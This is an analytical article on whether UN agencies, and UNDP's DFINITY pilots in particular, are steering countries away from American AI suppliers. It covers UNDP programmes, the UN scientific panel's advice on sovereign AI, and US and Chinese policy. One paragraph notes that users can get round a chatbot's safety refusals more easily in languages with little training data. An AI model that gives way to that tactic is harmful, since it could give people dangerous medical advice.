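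Pasicko writes in UNDP's *Blockchain for public good* that putting blockchain to work "requires more than technology" and mentions capable institutions and trusted partnerships. He is probably right, but an institution with capable staff and trusted partners could also run an ordinary database well. UNDP would therefore need to show what the blockchain adds in the places where it works.

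## Is the UN steering countries away from American AI?

The pilots don't support the suggestion in Sputnik's headline that the UN is steering countries away from American AI. They are a project of one lab inside one UN agency. That agency also gives African developers computing time from Amazon and Microsoft, and it has teamed up with Google to train African civil servants. The work of the UN's scientific panel on AI is a better basis for the headline. In November 2026 the panel told governments that they could benefit from AI without building the most powerful models, but a ministry could follow that advice fully and still pay for Amazon's services.

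### Which part of the UN decided what?

In a headline, "the UN" can mean 193 governments, the Secretary-General or an "internal startup" in Istanbul. The Sputnik story would be very big if it reported a vote by the governments. They all have a vote in the General Assembly, which has dealt with AI several times. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, points out that the United States produced the first UN resolution on AI and that China followed. The titles of the two 2024 resolutions, which appear in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, concern "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and cooperation on capacity-building, and neither suggests opposition to any country's suppliers.

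In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two permanent bodies on AI. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who assess the evidence. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it may tell a ministry what is known about AI but not what to buy. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments, and delegations from 163 countries came to its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to a United Nations document, its topics include open-source software and open AI models. This is probably the closest that member states have come to promoting an alternative to the closed models of companies like OpenAI, but it is only a topic for discussion, and American companies publish open models too.

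UNDP also answers to an Executive Board of 36 member states. If UNDP wanted to move its work away from American technology, the board would probably debate it, because some members would strongly object. A partnership "to explore the deployment" of one supplier's product is a much smaller decision.

Secretary-General António Guterres has talked about AI mostly as a danger that countries are poorly prepared for. On 23 November 2026 he co-hosted an AI safety summit in Barbados to help countries that lack the capacity to deal with the risks. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has spoken more directly about dependence. In a United Nations release about the panel's July report,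 Gill warned that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". That warning would apply equally to Chinese and American systems, and perhaps to one from DFINITY, which is based in Zurich.

Gill's office also helps governments write national AI strategies, which gives it a good opportunity to steer them away from American providers. It launched a blueprint for such strategies in New York on 21 September. Lesotho, the first country to use it, is starting with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. The programme for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026) lists a director of data-centre reliability at Microsoft as the launch's moderator and an executive from the Emirati AI company G42 as a panellist. Microsoft's role makes it unlikely that the office is trying to steer Lesotho away from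 American cloud providers.

The DFINITY pilots are a much lower-level effort than any of this. AltFinLab didn't need a General Assembly vote to start them, and UNDP's announcement mentions neither Guterres nor Gill. It includes remarks from UNDP's Chief Digital Officer, so the agency's management clearly supports the partnership, but his remarks were about helping countries understand and test new technologies.

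### What else is UNDP doing with AI?

A small project can still have a large influence if a ministry treats it as the UN's recommendation. An official choosing between Amazon and DFINITY might well be impressed that UNDP is working with DFINITY, but could be equally impressed by UNDP's work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, most of which is larger.

| UNDP programme | When | Where | What it offers |
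|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots with DFINITY | Announced August 2026 | Five countries, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia | Tests of sovereign cloud and decentralized AI |
| AI 10 Billion, with the African Development Bank | Launched February 2026 | Five African countries, then twenty by the end of 2027 | A target of $1 billion of investment a year |
| Computing grants | February 2026 | 130 innovators in Africa | 1.5 million hours on GPUs |
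| AI training for officials | September 2026 | The bank's African member countries | Free online courses |
| Partnership with the GSMA | October 2026 | Africa | Better access to computing |
| "AI sovereignty" workshop | December 2026 | South Africa, Rwanda, Malawi, Zambia and Togo | Five days in Johannesburg for young innovators |

The three groups of five countries in this table can't all be the same. The pilots are probably spread over three continents, while the other two programmes are African. UNDP has not named the five countries for AI 10 Billion either.

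AI 10 Billion is the largest of these by far. According to UNDP (2026), in each country the two organisations will look for where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together to pay for them. UNDP's examples include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages and software that helps nurses in small clinics decide what to do. UNDP writes of "orchestrating" the billion dollars a year, which means most of the money would have to come from others.

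The AI 10 Billion Initiative's jobs target has changed since its launch. In February the partners hoped to mobilise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026), the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's report on the launch event, put the number at up to 45 million. By October UNDP was writing that the initiative could "contribute to" 25 million jobs over the next decade, for the same $10 billion. That is $400 per job, little more than the price of a cheap laptop, so the forecast presumably includes jobs that appear because the whole economy becomes more productive. It would be very hard to check afterwards how many of those jobs the initiative caused.

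Even if AI 10 Billion raises only a fraction of the money, its choice of suppliers will matter much more than the pilots'. A billion dollars a year spread over twenty countries is $50 million each. If a tenth of the total went on rented computing, cloud companies would receive $100 million a year. Hosting all five DFINITY pilots would cost $18,000 a year, at the $300 a month per country assumed earlier. The cloud companies needn't be American, and some of the money could go to local data centres or even to DFINITY. What AI 10 Billion finances will therefore be better evidence than the pilots of whether UNDP is moving countries away from American AI.

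UNDP may be better prepared for those choices than for the pilots. It has published a study of six AI computing deployments hosted by African countries, which examines how to turn an investment in machines into lasting national capability. UNDP could apply those lessons to each AI 10 Billion project by asking who owns the machines, whose model runs on them and what happens if either supplier withdraws. The same questions apply to a DFINITY pilot, but they matter more for a $50 million contract.

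The two most recent programmes are harder to judge. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that UNDP and the GSMA, the mobile network operators' association, want better access to computing to be a priority of their partnership. Mobile operators already own buildings, power supplies and cables in most African countries, so they could plausibly house machines that a ministry controls, but they could just as well resell a hyperscaler's cloud. The Johannesburg workshop sounds closer to what Sputnik meant, at least by its name. *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a week of young people building AI solutions. They may learn useful skills and come to think poorly of American cloud contracts, but five days of training won't change which supplier their governments use.

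### The American companies in UN programmes

The computing grants show that UNDP is not avoiding American suppliers. At the Nairobi forum, which UNDP co-hosted with Kenya and Italy on 9 and 10 February 2026, the organisers promised 1.5 million GPU hours to 130 African innovators through Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium, and the American hyperscalers AWS and Microsoft.

The grant is generous. The average share is about 11,500 hours, enough to run one GPU continuously for nearly sixteen months. At the speed assumed earlier for CT scans, one innovator could use that share to analyse the scans of 200,000 patients almost seven times over. If a GPU hour costs $3, which is a rough guess, the whole grant is worth $4.5 million, or 250 times the yearly hosting bill for the five pilots.

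It could also tie start-ups to one provider, a risk the French competition authority has raised about large free credits. A developer in Nairobi who spends a year building on Microsoft's tools may find it easier to stay than to leave when the free hours run out. UNDP could reduce this risk cheaply by offering the innovators a few hours of help setting up their projects so that they can be moved to another provider.

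The training programme raises a different concern. In September, UNDP's AI Hub for Sustainable Development, the African Development Bank, Google and the learning company Apolitical opened free courses for African public officials. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026) lists a course called "Smarter Procurement with AI". Stanford University Online and an Italian business school developed the training, while Google and Apolitical supply the platform and content. A ministry's buyers would therefore learn about AI with the help of a company that wants to sell it to them, although it is not scandalous for a company to pay for lessons and the course may be excellent. The DFINITY partnership raises the same concern, since governments are to design frameworks for decentralized cloud through a blockchain academy.

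The AI Hub has involved G7 countries and companies from the start. According to UNDP, the G7 endorsed the Hub, Italy's industry ministry leads it with UNDP, and it opened in Rome in June 2025 with 25 partnerships that involved Italian, EU and G7 companies. Another of the Hub's projects, on cybersecurity for African start-ups, includes Cisco's training scheme.

Other UN agencies also work with American AI companies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, launched a commission on "AI for Good" in July 2026 with more than 40 founding members. They include people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, Stokel-Walker writes. Sam Altman of OpenAI was due to brief the Security Council in September.

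One part of UNDP is testing an alternative to the hyperscalers while another is giving away their services. This apparent contradiction probably arises because each unit brings in the suppliers it knows. The AI Hub in Rome grew out of the G7 and partners with G7 companies, while AltFinLab in Istanbul, which grew out of work on crowdfunding and blockchain, partners with blockchain foundations. Nobody seems to have decided which of these suppliers should provide a country's cloud. That is a reasonable way to experiment, but the recommendation a ministry gets may depend on which UNDP office it contacts.

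Some critics think the UN does too little to reduce dependence, which is nearly the opposite of Sputnik's headline. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's plans reinforce the concentration its own experts warn about. The partners in Nairobi and New York give this criticism some support.

### What the scientific panel advises

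The panel published a short report on "AI capacity-building" just before the Barbados summit, the second in a series of thematic briefs. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), its main message is that countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, and should choose based on the problem, their resources and national priorities. The panel wrote that countries could develop narrower systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models to local needs, "thus enabling sovereign AI".

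The panel evidently uses "sovereign AI" more loosely than DFINITY does. It says that governments can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, local data and *rented* computing. A ministry that spent three weeks adapting a downloaded model on Amazon's machines would have sovereign AI in the panel's sense, but it would fail DFINITY's standard, at least until it moved the finished model to its own server. The panel's version seems more sensible for this kind of work. Amazon could inconvenience the ministry by interrupting the job, but it couldn't take back the adapted file once the ministry had it. The ministry would still have to keep sensitive recordings off Amazon's machines, or remove the names first.

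The panel's best argument for adapting models is that they work less well in many languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, so systems that work well in English may not serve everyone equally. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. The panel had already written in July that most languages "are either excluded or have much lower performance", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*.

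Safety is also worse in some languages with little training data, because users can get around a model's protections more easily. A chatbot that refuses in English to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine might recommend it in a language that its makers hardly tested. For a health ministry, this is a more immediate problem than a kill switch, and moving the chatbot to a different cloud would not fix it.

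Suppose the health ministry wants software that turns nurses' spoken notes into text in a language with four million speakers. If it followed the panel's advice, it might proceed like this:

1. Native speakers record and write out 400 sentences of the kind that nurses really say, including local dialects.
2. The ministry tries several existing systems on them, American ones included, and counts the sentences with serious mistakes.
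3. If one of them is good enough, the ministry uses it and stops there.
4. If none is, the ministry collects more recordings, with the nurses' consent, and adapts an open-weight model on rented GPUs.
5. It tests the adapted model on the original 400 sentences, which it has kept out of the training data, and then runs it on its own server.

Four hundred sentences are enough for a decision this coarse. If a system gets 10% of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%, so a system that gets 20% wrong is clearly worse. A few native speakers could produce such a test in a couple of weeks, and the ministry could reuse it whenever a supplier promised that its new model was much better.

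The third step is the one relevant to Sputnik's headline. If an American model passes the test, the panel's advice gives the ministry no reason to reject it, though the ministry may have other reasons. If all the American models fail, the ministry has a reason unrelated to geopolitics to look elsewhere. In September 2026, Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. Morocco still depends on a foreign company for these tools, but that company offered what Morocco needed.

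The panel also considers data the most reusable investment and the least funded. Investing in data makes sense as protection against dependence, because nurses' recordings could train an Alibaba model this year and a Meta model the next, whereas skills in one company's tools lose their value when the ministry stops using them. None of the pilots' public criteria mentions data of this kind. A pilot that produced a good set of recordings or carefully labelled X-rays would benefit the country even if the country never used DFINITY's network again.

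The panel's figures on use are further evidence that the UN does not want countries to give up American tools. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, and about two billion people were offline. The panel presents the lower rate as a problem. American products are among the most widely used in the world, so advice to avoid them would probably widen the gap, at least for a few years.

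Some coverage made the brief sound more political, as had happened with the pilots. Boechat writes that the panel urged countries to build their own systems "rather than rely mainly on advanced foreign technologies". UNIN's summary merely states that frontier models are not the only route and that governments should decide which one suits them. Xinhua was more careful than Boechat on this point. It kept the panel's full list of options, including the use of existing systems, even though it belongs to the Chinese state, which has an obvious interest in the idea that open models are good enough.

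Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese researcher on the panel, goes further. She thinks African countries may stay dependent on outsiders unless they build AI themselves. Capital Ethiopia's *AI is fuelling the 'Digital Colonisation' of Africa, warns UN Scientist* (2026) reported her remarks and identified her in its headline only as a "UN scientist", but panel members serve in a personal capacity, so this is her opinion rather than the UN's. The panel had moved slightly towards her view in July, when it wrote that countries increasingly need computing within their own borders to keep their autonomy. It added, however, that this computing could be public or private, so a data centre owned by Microsoft could qualify.

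### What Washington and Beijing offer instead

US policy on which AI other countries should use is much more explicit than anything at the UN. On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that contain chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One declared aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, mainly China, by encouraging them to use American AI instead.

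Such a package could be very attractive to the health ministry. One group of suppliers would provide a working system for reading scans, perhaps with a cheap loan, and the ministry wouldn't need engineers who understand every part. But every layer would be subject to American law, so a single sanctions order could stop both the cloud service and any model that its maker runs. DFINITY's technology competes only with the hosting part of the package.

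American policy has also given countries reasons to look elsewhere. Earlier in 2026 the US administration temporarily restricted access to advanced models, which led to calls in India for faster work on sovereign AI. For a government worried about a kill switch, this episode is probably more persuasive than anything in UNDP's press release, because the US administration would be able to cut off access.

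The US objection at the UN is to international control over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 of the 193 member states didn't vote.

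The UN panel's later advice that countries could manage without building the leading models doesn't seem to prove the objection right, although an American diplomat could argue that it does. The panel can't require anything, and Oweke, who helped to create it, told Stokel-Walker that the UN was unlikely to change anything materially in the short run. Member states can review the powers of the panel and the Dialogue only in 2027 or 2028. Oweke thought any larger role for the UN would depend on convincing the US government, and he called that "an extremely uphill task".

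China says it supports UN cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The organisation would be a Chinese initiative rather than part of the UN, but Guterres has been willing to appear at Chinese AI events. He addressed the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, about two months before Altman's briefing in New York. The Secretary-General's job more or less requires him to talk to both sides.

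The strongest argument that the UN is moving countries away from American AI therefore involves China, and it doesn't require anyone to intend that outcome. The panel recommends open-weight models as one possible route, and the best of them are mostly Chinese. If many ministries take that advice, they will download more models from Alibaba and Moonshot and rent fewer from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though no UN body told them to prefer Chinese companies. American companies could prevent much of this by publishing better open models. The shift would also be partial, because a ministry without its own GPUs might run its Chinese model on servers rented from Amazon, with chips from Nvidia.
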